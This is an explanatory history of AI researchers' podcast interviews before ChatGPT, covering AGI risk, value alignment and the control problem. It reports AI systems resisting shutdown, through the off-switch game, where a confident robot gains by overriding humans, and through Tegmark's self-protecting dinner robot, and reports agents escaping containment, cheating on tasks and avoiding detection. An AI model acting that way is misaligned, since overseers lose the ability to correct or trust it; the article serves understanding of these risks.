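# AI guests on Lex Fridman's podcast before ChatGPT, 2018 to 2022

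## From an MIT course to a mass-audience podcast

The *Lex Fridman Podcast* is a series of long interviews hosted by Lex Fridman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It began in 2018 with guests who mostly worked on artificial intelligence. Fridman asked them many of the same questions, including whether machines would one day think as well as people, how soon, and whether that was something to fear. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the podcast had more than 330 episodes. These recordings contain much of what prominent researchers said publicly about general AI, at length and unscripted, before that date.

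Fridman grew up in the Soviet Union and moved to the United States at about eleven. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) in *The Idiot* (2025), he finished a doctorate at Drexel University in 2014, on what can be learned about people from how they use computers and phones, and joined MIT a year later. He had already tried podcasting with *Take It Uneasy*, whose guests came mostly from judo.

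The AI series grew out of teaching. In January 2018 MIT offered 6.S099, *Artificial General Intelligence*. The page for one of its guest lectures, Tenenbaum's *MIT AGI*, describes the course as an engineering approach to "possible research paths toward building human-level intelligence". A copy of the course page at Tencent Cloud dates the first lecture to 22 January and lists AI safety and ethics among the additional topics. The class had an outside audience from the start, and the YouTube description of a 2018 guest talk by the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls it "free and open to everyone".

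Fridman opens the first interview, *Max Tegmark: Life 3.0*, by saying that he sat down with Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as part of the course 6.S099. The video went up on YouTube in April 2018. The audio feed opened with the same conversation on 26 August, according to the episode list in MyPodcastData's *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Only the first two audio descriptions, for the interviews with Tegmark and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, mention the course. By mid-2019 the descriptions listed each conversation as part of "the Artificial Intelligence podcast", and in 2020 Fridman renamed the show after himself.

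MIT's *Lectures on Deep Learning, Robotics, and AI* lists, under 2018, a talk on "meta-learning and self-play" by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Some third-party lists seem to confuse this lecture with Fridman's interview of Sutskever in May 2020 (episode #94). OpenAI published GPT-2, a neural network trained to predict text, between the two, so misdating a remark can make Sutskever look more or less prescient than he was.

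Four terms recur in the interviews. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Value alignment* means making an AI system's goals match what people want. The *control problem* is how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Guests did not always distinguish alignment from control, and the two overlap, since a machine whose goals reliably matched what people want would need much less controlling.

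### The Autopilot study and the audience

A paper about cars turned a lecture-hall project into a mass-audience show. Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates by itself in some conditions, but the driver has to stay ready to take over. Earlier research on people who supervise automation predicted that such drivers would stop paying attention. Fridman's group could check this because it had been recording drivers in their cars for months or years at a time with video, audio and vehicle sensors, a method that *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) calls a naturalistic driving study.

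On 5 April 2019 the group released *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and marked 8,729 of them as "tricky situations" that could in theory have led to a crash. Business Insider reported at the time that the study drew on 21 vehicles and that the researchers counted a reaction as late if it took more than one second. They found no late reactions and concluded that the drivers had maintained "functional vigilance".

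The count of zero in 8,729 is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers examined only situations that ended with Autopilot disengaging. A driver who missed a hazard, left Autopilot on and came to no harm would not appear in the count. The researchers acknowledged this limit and the small sample, and warned against extending the result to Autopilot users in general.

Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who studies how people work with automated systems, called the study "deeply flawed" and objected to its method and sample size. Edward Niedermeyer, in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, focused on who the drivers were. Some had borrowed MIT's own cars after a background check and more training than an ordinary buyer gets. Others were Tesla owners the researchers had recruited partly through online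 forums, where enthusiasm for the company was high and some members owned its shares. Such people might well drive carefully when a camera was pointed at them. Niedermeyer also reported that Fridman had blocked the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar on Twitter after she suggested that he seek peer review.

Tesla saw neither critic as neutral, but their objections about sampling hold regardless of who makes them. Niedermeyer disclosed that Fridman had blocked him too. When Cummings became an adviser to the US road-safety regulator in 2021, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called her record "extremely biased against Tesla". Vice's *Elon Musk Claims New Government Traffic Safety Advisor Is 'Biased Against Tesla'* noted that she sat on the board of a company that makes lidar, a laser sensor that Tesla refuses to use, but also that she had publicly said lidar was not the answer.

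Later work also weakened the reassuring reading. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), Morando, Gershon and colleagues analysed 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off in uneventful highway driving. Drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. Their most frequent off-road glances were down or to the centre of the dashboard, for purposes unrelated to driving, and 22% of those lasted more than two seconds. Electrek pointed out that the data came from the project Fridman had previously led. Both findings can be true, since a driver may look away more often and still react in time. But the later one makes it harder to treat the earlier zero as evidence that drivers were generally attentive. MIT later removed the 2019 paper from its website.

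Musk liked the 2019 result, quoted it on Twitter (selectively, in Niedermeyer's view) and invited Fridman to Tesla's headquarters. The interview, episode #18, appeared on the audio feed on 12 April 2019, a week after the paper. It lasts 33 minutes and is mostly about engineering. According to CJR, it raised Fridman's viewership from the thousands into the millions and gave him access to Silicon Valley. Musk returned in November for a conversation that was partly about government oversight of AI.

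Fridman's own page for the show listed 35,417,009 listens and views by 31 May 2020, combining figures from YouTube and the podcast host Blubrry. The total counts plays, so one listener could account for dozens. It averages roughly 350,000 plays for each of the hundred or so episodes then available, a very large audience for conversations about reinforcement learning and neural networks.

### Who came, and who did not

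The table lists the AI episodes that matter most for the debate about AGI. Dates are for the audio release, by day for the first fifty episodes and by month after that.

| No. | Guest | Date | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Max Tegmark | 26 August 2018 | Physicist, MIT; Future of Life Institute |
| 3 | Steven Pinker | 17 October 2018 | Psychologist, Harvard |
| 4 | Yoshua Bengio | 20 October 2018 | Deep-learning researcher, Montreal |
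| 9 | Stuart Russell | 9 December 2018 | Computer scientist, Berkeley |
| 17 | Greg Brockman | 3 April 2019 | Co-founder and technology chief, OpenAI |
| 18 | Elon Musk | 12 April 2019 | Chief executive, Tesla and SpaceX |
| 36 | Yann LeCun | 31 August 2019 | Chief AI scientist, Facebook |
| 38 | François Chollet | 14 September 2019 | AI researcher, Google |
| 43 | Gary Marcus | 3 October 2019 | Cognitive scientist; critic of deep learning |
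| 49 | Elon Musk | 12 November 2019 | As above |
| 83 | Nick Bostrom | March 2020 | Philosopher, Oxford |
| 94 | Ilya Sutskever | May 2020 | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI |
| 215 | Wojciech Zaremba | August 2021 | Co-founder, OpenAI |
| 258 | Yann LeCun | January 2022 | Chief AI scientist, Meta |
| 299 | Demis Hassabis | July 2022 | Chief executive, DeepMind |
| 333 | Andrej Karpathy | October 2022 | Former head of AI, Tesla |

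Ten of the sixteen rows fall in the first fifty episodes, and the full guest list is just as lopsided. It is easiest to follow in *Lexicap*, the index Karpathy put online shortly before he became a guest himself. Under a strict rule that counts only guests whose main professional field was AI or robotics, including self-driving cars, 28 of episodes 1 to 50 qualify. A looser rule that also admits Tegmark, the compiler engineer Chris Lattner and both Musk interviews gives 32. In episodes 251 to 300, only LeCun and Hassabis meet the strict rule, and the looser one adds Musk. The index is missing five episodes from that later range, but their guests came from other fields and included the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and the comedian Bobby Lee.

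Historians, comedians, martial artists, bitcoin advocates and people discussing Ukraine took the places of AI guests. AI guests became more frequent again in the second half of 2022, when Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind, the game programmer John Carmack, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Karpathy all appeared within about three months. Still, the AI guests of 2018 and 2019 were closer to a cross-section of the field, including university professors, start-up founders and sceptics of deep learning, than the handful who appeared in 2021 and 2022, when several of the most senior worked for the companies building the largest models. A change of tone between the two periods may come partly from the change in guests.

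Some of the best-known voices on AI's dangers did not appear on the podcast in these years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued since the 2000s that a superhuman AI would by default destroy humanity, came on only in 2023; he follows Karpathy and Sam Altman of OpenAI in Fridman's own list. The list does not include Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models; Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks; or Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the social harms of large language models, whom Google forced out in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on that subject. It is unknown whether Fridman invited any of them.

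The podcast still covered the subject without them. Tegmark, Russell and Bostrom argued for taking AGI's dangers seriously, and Michael Kearns (#50) and Ayanna Howard (#66) discussed fairness and ethics. But listeners heard little from people trying to align actual language models, and they did not hear the field's most pessimistic writer until after ChatGPT's release. Gebru's absence matters most for the later episodes, where her objections to language models would have been clearly relevant.

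Karpathy's collection is also the most convenient way to consult the recordings, but it has limits. He made the transcripts by downloading the audio from YouTube and running it through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. They stop at episode #325, skip six episode numbers and do not mark who is speaking. They also contain errors, such as a passage in the Tegmark transcript where people who expect aliens to rescue humanity are "leveling us into a false sense of security". Tegmark surely said "lulling". A short quotation from the transcripts may therefore have the wrong words or be attributed to the wrong speaker.

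### The interviewing

Fridman first asked Tegmark whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, which he introduced as an easy question. They then discussed consciousness, whether an AGI needs a body and whether it would want to preserve itself. Fridman usually asks very large questions in plain words and lets guests answer at length with few interruptions. He tends to offer his own opinions as further questions.

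Fridman also repeats his questions, which is useful to historians. The outlines that MyPodcastData reproduces for autumn 2019 show the same headings for different guests. Peter Norvig of Google, Gary Marcus, and David Ferrucci, who led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, all discussed what would make a good test of intelligence. Ferrucci's outline also lists the timeline of AGI and concerns about AI, Norvig's lists future threats, and the physicist Michio Kaku's lists existential risk. Few other sources record so many people in the field answering such similar questions so close together.

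Critics say Fridman's questions are too gentle. In a 2023 Business Insider article, Julia Black called the podcast a "safe space for the anti-woke tech elite" and, according to CJR's summary, depicted Fridman as playing up his MIT credentials to gain access. She quoted an unnamed AI researcher who thought he might have "abandoned academic rigor in pursuit of fame". In *Jeff Bezos wants Elon Musk to know Blue Origin is serious now*, published in The Verge later that year, Lopatto described Fridman as "a softball interviewer" with a following among the tech elite, and thought this was why Bezos had picked the show to promote his rocket company.

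Two of Fridman's colleagues at MIT defended him in the Boston Globe in 2024. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, said that Fridman was "helping people understand science" and worked at a higher intellectual level than many science journalists. The computational biologist Manolis Kellis praised him for listening in order to learn, without pushing an agenda. Both men had been guests on the podcast, Kellis four times by the end of 2020.

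The complaints are most serious when a guest has something to sell or hide, as politicians and chief executives often do. They matter less when a professor is explaining why deep learning will or will not lead to AGI, because patience brings out detail that a combative interviewer would have cut off. Even so, Fridman seldom pressed his guests as hard as Tegmark pressed him in the first episode. Tegmark asked whether he would accept surgery during which he felt terrible pain and afterwards forgot it, and Fridman gave way almost at once. The recordings are therefore better evidence of what guests believed than of how well their beliefs stood up to the strongest objection. To test Pinker's optimism against Russell's worries, for example, a listener has to compare their separate episodes, recorded within weeks of each other in late 2018.

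## 2018: the case for concern about AGI and the first doubts

Tegmark's case for concern starts from his definition of intelligence, given in the first Lex Fridman Podcast interview, as "the ability to accomplish complex goals". By this definition, a chess program has some intelligence and doesn't need feelings. There are also many kinds of intelligence, since a good investor may be a bad poet, and being intelligent doesn't imply having any particular motives. Evolution gave animals an instinct for self-preservation because those without it left fewer descendants, but Tegmark saw no reason to assume that a mind designed by people would have it.

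Tegmark nevertheless expected most capable machines to protect themselves, an argument he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom. A very intelligent machine with an open-ended task will break it into smaller ones, and staying in working order will almost always be among them, because a broken machine can't finish the task. Tegmark's example was a robot that goes out to buy food and cook an Italian dinner. If someone attacks it on the way, it has an incentive to run away or defend itself, even though it doesn't fear death. A more ambitious task would add an incentive to acquire resources. Researchers call such aims *instrumental goals*, meaning goals an agent pursues because they help it achieve another goal.

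Tegmark said the danger comes when the machine's goals conflict with people's. If intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, the more intelligent side will tend to get its way, even without malice. People had recently wiped out a species of rhinoceros without hating rhinos, he said, because the animals' goals did not match theirs. Two-year-olds, by contrast, live safely among far more intelligent adults because their parents' goals are aligned with their own. So before anyone releases an AGI, it has to understand, adopt, and retain people's goals.

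This argument is weakest where it relies on the dinner robot's incentive to defend itself. It doesn't establish how strong that incentive is or what else the robot would weigh against it. A robot that also cared about not hurting passers-by might accept losing the groceries.

Tegmark said the technical problem was only half of value alignment. The other half was deciding whose values the machine should have, which he did not want to leave to "a bunch of dudes in some tech company". He also did not want to wait for humanity to agree, and proposed starting with "kindergarten ethics", the rules almost everybody accepts. He complained that engineers had not built in even those. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, killed everyone on board by setting the autopilot to descend into the Alps, and the computer carried out the command although it had maps of the terrain. The case is closer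 to misuse than to a machine with goals of its own, but it shows how little of what everyone agrees on had been built into the software.

### Proofs as a sign of AGI

Fridman asked what it would take for a machine to have a moment like Andrew Wiles's in 1994, when he completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than three centuries. Setting aside whether the machine would feel anything, Tegmark thought that by the time it could "independently come up with that level of proofs", it would be "probably quite close to AGI".

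The results of 2026 allow a check on the arguments of 2018. In November, a proof that AI helped produce settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In October, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard the logic problem 3-SAT is. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

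Tegmark's condition has been met, or very nearly met. People still chose most of the problems, but Wiles also worked on a problem someone else had posed, Fermat's Last Theorem, and a single prompt is not much help.

It is harder to say whether AGI is therefore close, though some forecasters in late 2026 expect it within a few years. An AGI would have to match people at all kinds of tasks, and models have learned to do some things people find hard before some that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, and most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The remark may turn out to be right about timing, but it was less accurate about what such proofs require, since a machine can evidently do mathematics at this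 level and still misread a picture.

### Russell and the machine that is sure of itself

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, appeared on the podcast in December 2018. Tegmark had described what a machine might do in pursuit of its goal, but Russell objected to giving it a fixed goal at all. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, he pointed out that AI shares a basic design with statistics, control theory and operations research, in which somebody supplies an objective from outside and the procedure optimises it. He called the result the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and died of misery and starvation. Russell said that correctly specifying the full range of human concerns in advance is possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice.

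A wrong objective would matter less if people could correct the machine afterwards, but Russell's central claim is that a machine which takes its objective as "gospel truth" has no reason to accept correction. Even if you were jumping up and down and shouting that it was about to destroy the world, he says, it would be "tough luck to you", because the machine already has its standard of what is right and your shouting is not part of it. He proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want and having it treat their behaviour as evidence. If someone then says "Don't do that", the machine learns something about the goal it is trying to achieve, and it defers.

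Russell also described what he calls the gorilla problem. The gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans, who are more intelligent, and gorillas have lost control of their future. He thought this was a poor way to state the problem on its own, because if greater intelligence is itself the danger, the only option is not to build it, and he did not think that was feasible. The Midas version attributes the danger to a faulty design, which engineers can change.

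### The off-switch game

Russell had already worked on the mathematics. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, analyses a robot whose objective is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain how valuable a particular action would be to that human. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

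Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The robot's three choices are then worth:

- acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a human who judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is better because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. Its gain over acting is 4, the expected loss that the human prevents (0.2 × 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human who always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

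If the human errs with probability *e*, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This falls to 4, the value of acting without deferring, when the human is wrong one time in three. The table repeats the calculation for more confident robots.

| Robot's estimate that the action is bad | Acting | Deferring, human never errs | Deferring, human errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
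|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | about 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9 | any error at all |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a human, even a perfect one, and does worse if the human sometimes makes mistakes. The middle row is perhaps more worrying, because even a robot that is only 99% sure does better to override anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty.

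Sometimes we would want a robot to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch. Designers also can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use, so they have to get the level of uncertainty about right.

Later work has narrowed the result. In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and the game's inventors noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, lets the robot know things that the human does not. Even a robot helping a perfectly rational human then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, and letting the two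 exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. This is a serious limit, because a machine much more capable than people will usually know things they do not. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts the case for deference only where the machine's uncertainty is well calibrated and the human's interventions are a good enough guide to what people want.

A more basic gap is that the robot in the game already has the human's goals as its own and is unsure only what they are. The theorem explains why such a machine would accept correction, but not how to train one.

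### Moonshine, dates and drug trials

Russell put the median estimate among AI researchers at 40 to 50 years, and his own guess was longer. He thought superhuman AI needed about half a dozen more breakthroughs, but he warned that breakthroughs can come overnight.

Russell's example was nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leader of the field, dismissed talk of getting energy from the transformation of atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell said the physicists had refused to believe in a superweapon because they did not want it to be true, and he saw the same "motivated cognition" in AI. He said researchers who had spent decades telling philosophers that human-level AI was possible were now calling it impossible when people worried about it. Tegmark had made the point more bluntly with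 Upton Sinclair's quip about the man whose income depends on not believing something.

The comparison shows that an eminent scientist's confidence is weak evidence that a technology is far off. It gives less support to the idea that AGI could arrive suddenly, because physicists in 1933 already knew the energy was there and lacked one idea, whereas Russell himself counted about six missing ones. His forecast of "longer than 40 to 50 years" now looks too cautious, but his case for starting early did not depend on the date. He said that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 75 years, we would certainly be doing something about it.

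Russell wanted testing to be the first step. A surgeon with a bad idea finds out after three or four patients, but a drug company may sell billions of pills before anyone notices the heart attacks. That is why the US Food and Drug Administration requires trials in stages, with criteria for passing each one. Russell argued that software spreads the way pills do, but nothing protected the public from "a bunch of undergraduates with too much caffeine".

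Social media was his main example. An algorithm that maximises clicks can match articles to people's tastes, but it gets even more clicks if it also changes people so that they are easier to predict. He thought it did this by pushing them towards extremes. He cited no measurements, but the example still illustrates the Midas problem well, because the objective was simple and nobody had asked for the side effect. He admitted that nobody had worked out what the trial stages for an algorithm would be. In the meantime, he suggested standards on bias and a rule that machines must identify themselves as machines.

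### Pinker and Bengio in October 2018

The doubters had spoken first. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steven Pinker*, the psychologist distinguishes two fears and calls both incoherent.

One concern is that a superior machine would subjugate us. Pinker thought this confused intelligence with a will to power. He argued that the two go together in humans because natural selection is a competition, but that the ability to solve problems does not by itself create a wish to dominate. "Its goals will be whatever we set its goals as," he said, and only an idiot would set the goal of maximising power. Tegmark agreed that intelligence need not come with an instinct to dominate. But the dinner robot in his example protects itself without any will to power, and Pinker never addressed that argument.

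The other fear is collateral damage, as when a machine told to make paperclips turns us into paperclips. Pinker's objection to this one is much better. The story requires engineers who can build a machine that cures cancer but are too stupid to specify that it should not kill the patients, and a machine that can find the cure without grasping what "cure" means. A system that pursued one goal and ignored everything else would be an example of "artificial stupidity". Every real system trades off several aims, and a car, for example, has brakes as well as an engine.

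This is a fair criticism of the cruder stories, and today's language models are good at working out what an instruction means. But understanding a wish is only the first of Tegmark's three requirements, and a machine can meet it without adopting the wish as its own goal. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". An agent has little reason to avoid detection unless it has some grasp that people would object. The incidents are also evidence against Pinker's claim that a machine's goals will be whatever we set.

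Pinker's other argument was that engineers test a system before they put it in charge of anything important. He credited this culture with the steep fall in deaths from plane crashes, fires and accidents at work. Fridman agreed warmly, and said he found it "a little bit offensive" to suggest that people like him would forget about safety. Pinker added that he would worry if the culture changed. Russell replied, in effect, that software had never had that culture, or at least had no regulator to enforce it.

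Pinker also thought that people have a limited "worry budget", and that worrying about remote scenarios breeds fatalism. He wanted people to worry instead about climate change, nuclear war, cybersecurity and pandemics; the Covid-19 pandemic began less than eighteen months later.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was milder. In his episode, *Yoshua Bengio*, he called existential risk "a very unlikely consideration, but still worth academic investigation", and compared it to the risk from a meteorite. He said an AI getting loose did not fit his understanding of current neural networks. He wanted public debate to focus first on surveillance by face recognition, autonomous weapons, jobs, discrimination and the concentration of power, some of which could threaten democracy. The next year, Yann LeCun went further and called the larger question premature.

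Bengio was calm because of a technical judgement that, if correct, meant there was plenty of time. He told Fridman that making networks deeper would not solve their problems, and that learning itself needed "fairly drastic changes" before machines could understand the world in any deep way.

### Bengio's change of mind

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio described what happened next. He had read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and followed the argument about misaligned machines, but he did not change his work because he still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

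When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it performed. He had not expected its mastery of language. GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, showed clear progress on deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. His estimate for human-level AI dropped to "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

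In an interview later that year, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio reduced the reasoning to "one plus one equals two": nobody knows how to make such an AI safe, and it may come soon. He had come to accept the first point through Russell, and ChatGPT convinced him of the second. He also recalled what he might have said five or ten years earlier about machines smarter than people, "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want", which is close to Pinker's position. He had since also come to worry that, even with a safe method, someone could choose to build a machine that looks after its own interests.

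Bengio's reversal is good evidence about timelines, because he had made a technical prediction and saw it fail. It adds less to the case that a superhuman machine would escape control, because on that question he was mostly accepting arguments others had already made.

Bengio has since acted on his new view by launching LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI honest enough to serve as a guardrail for other systems. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). By September 2026 it also had CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), which also reports his call for guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

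In October, Bengio (2026) went further in an open letter published by Transformer, urging employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He admits in the letter that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Russell had said almost the same about the field on Fridman's podcast in 2018. Bengio's admission does not show that other sceptics have the same motive, and people can also be attached to alarm. Bengio wrote in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his own thinking.

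Some critics now think Bengio has his priorities backwards. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports journalist Alex Reisner's complaint that Bengio warned of AIs deceiving their creators but did not mention the fake videos already affecting public debate. In 2018, Bengio had urged the public to look first at such near-term harms. He rejects the choice between near-term and longer-term harms, and told Obsolete that the rules he wants would also cover disinformation, cyberattacks and human rights abuses.

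## 2019 to early 2020: whether the danger was worth discussing yet

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its technology chief, came on the podcast in April 2019, about three weeks after OpenAI announced an unusual company to fund its research. He thought the dangers of AGI were worth discussing because he expected AGI "certainly within our lifetimes" and perhaps much sooner than most people thought. In the episode, *Greg Brockman*, he started from what he called technological determinism. He said that two people invented the telephone on the same day, and that if Einstein had never been born, someone else would have found relativity, perhaps twenty years later. In his view, inventors can't decide whether a technology arrives, but they can "set the initial conditions" under which it does. His example was the internet, which stayed open for decades because the academics who built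 it wanted anyone to be able to plug in.

He conceded that an inventor may also change the timeline a little. That matters more than he suggested, because anyone trying to make AGI safe needs the time.

### OpenAI's company, its charter and GPT-2

OpenAI wanted a chance of building AGI first so that it could set the initial conditions for it. Around 2017 its leaders concluded that this would take "many billions of dollars", more than a nonprofit could raise. An ordinary company could raise the money but would have duties to its shareholders. The new company, OpenAI LP, capped investors' returns, and everything above the cap belonged to the original nonprofit. OpenAI announced a cap of 100 times their stake for the first investors, so $10 million could become at most $1 billion. Brockman said AGI would create so much value that the investors' share would be a small fraction of it. But almost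 no company succeeds on the scale needed to reach such a cap, and below it OpenAI LP would reward its investors much as any start-up does.

Fridman asked why OpenAI would not keep the power of an AGI to itself. Brockman cited the charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI had spent about a year writing. He also said that the nonprofit's board governed the company and had a duty to the mission, and that employees who believed in the mission would speak up if the company strayed from it.

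In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The Knowledge Project's *Greg Brockman* describes the worst of it as "the 72 hours that almost killed OpenAI". Brockman had counted on both the board and the staff to protect the charter, but he had not discussed what would happen if they disagreed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Fridman hopes the company will pursue AGI in a "slightly more organized, less dramatic way".

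OpenAI also removed the cap on returns in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint its directors. That stake may be worth a great deal, but it is less than Brockman described, which was a promise that nearly all the value of a successful AGI would go to the nonprofit.

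The charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. Brockman justified this by pointing to self-driving cars, where he said racing teams all take the fast path because each can see that the slower, safer one means losing. OpenAI would not try to "leapfrog" a leader who shared its mission. He added that other developers had to make similar promises. The weakness is that OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI, when it had the most to lose by saying yes.

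OpenAI had already shown a less demanding kind of restraint in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. Brockman feared that people would use the full model for fake news and abusive content. He was more worried about its successors, because GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of a model from the previous June. OpenAI was about to scale it up again by 10, 100 and 1,000 times without knowing what it would get. He wanted AI researchers to practise holding work back before they had to. Computer security researchers had needed years to settle on their own custom of reporting a flaw to the company privately and publishing it only if the company fails to act.

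Brockman admitted that the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model "could have gone either way". He then argued that caution was "almost definitionally" correct because some critics thought OpenAI should obviously release the model and others thought it obviously shouldn't. That argument leaves out the drawbacks of withholding a model, including for researchers who want to study it. A better argument is that OpenAI could release the model later but couldn't take it back once it was out. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so withholding it looks overcautious in hindsight, though it may still have been useful practice.

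### Measurement or a regulator

Brockman told Fridman that it was "not the time for regulation" of AGI but "the time for measurement". He wanted government bodies such as the US standards institute NIST to learn how fast the technology was advancing, and he wanted existing regulators to handle narrow uses such as self-driving cars. He feared that early rules would stifle a young field.

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, used his second interview (#49, November 2019) to call for a government agency that would oversee AI and check that it did not endanger the public, as other agencies do for medicines, cars and aircraft. He doubted that one would be created in time. He said regulators usually appear years after something terrible has happened, and gave the example of seat belts, which carmakers resisted long after the evidence for them was clear.

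The two proposals are more similar than they sound, because an agency can't regulate models if it can't measure what they do. They differ on what should happen in the meantime. Musk's seat-belt story is a good argument against waiting for proof of harm, but seat belts were a known remedy for a known danger, and in 2019 nobody could have told an AI agency what the equivalent was.

### LeCun: too early to ask

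On the podcast, Fridman asked Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, whether HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was flawed or evil when it killed the astronauts to protect its mission. LeCun answered "Neither" and called it a case of value misalignment. He said that a machine given an objective without constraints, such as not killing people, will do stupid or damaging things to achieve it.

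LeCun accepted the basic mechanism that Stuart Russell had described on the podcast nine months earlier, but disagreed about how new the problem was. A legal code tells people what they may do and sets penalties for doing otherwise. LeCun said this is exactly an objective function, the quantity a learning system tries to maximize or minimize. He said people had been designing such functions for one another for millennia, and he expected lawmaking and computer science to merge. He also wanted some limits hardwired into machines, similar to the Hippocratic oath.

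The comparison with law is useful but leaves out two reasons laws work. Most people would not murder even if it were legal, and the police can handle the exceptions because they are stronger than almost anyone they arrest. LeCun himself said that rules have to be flexible enough to break when they obviously don't apply. A machine can recognize those cases only if it already has the good judgement that the rules were supposed to supply.

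LeCun then said that none of these questions was really worth asking yet. Existing machines were specialised and did not fully pursue objectives, and until someone had an idea of how to design an autonomous intelligent system, asking how to design its objective was "a little too abstract". Russell asked "what if you succeed?", and Brockman had used almost the same words about OpenAI. Russell thought that a field spending billions to build something should work out beforehand what happens if it succeeds. LeCun thought such work would be wasted because the problem would depend on the eventual design.

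Russell and LeCun argued about the danger publicly on Facebook in October 2019. Russell illustrated the argument about instrumental goals with a robot that disables anyone who might switch it off before it has fetched the coffee. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards, and that people would correct the objective as problems appeared. Parliaments can correct laws because few lawbreakers can stop them, but the two men disagreed about whether people could still correct a machine's objective once the problem was visible.

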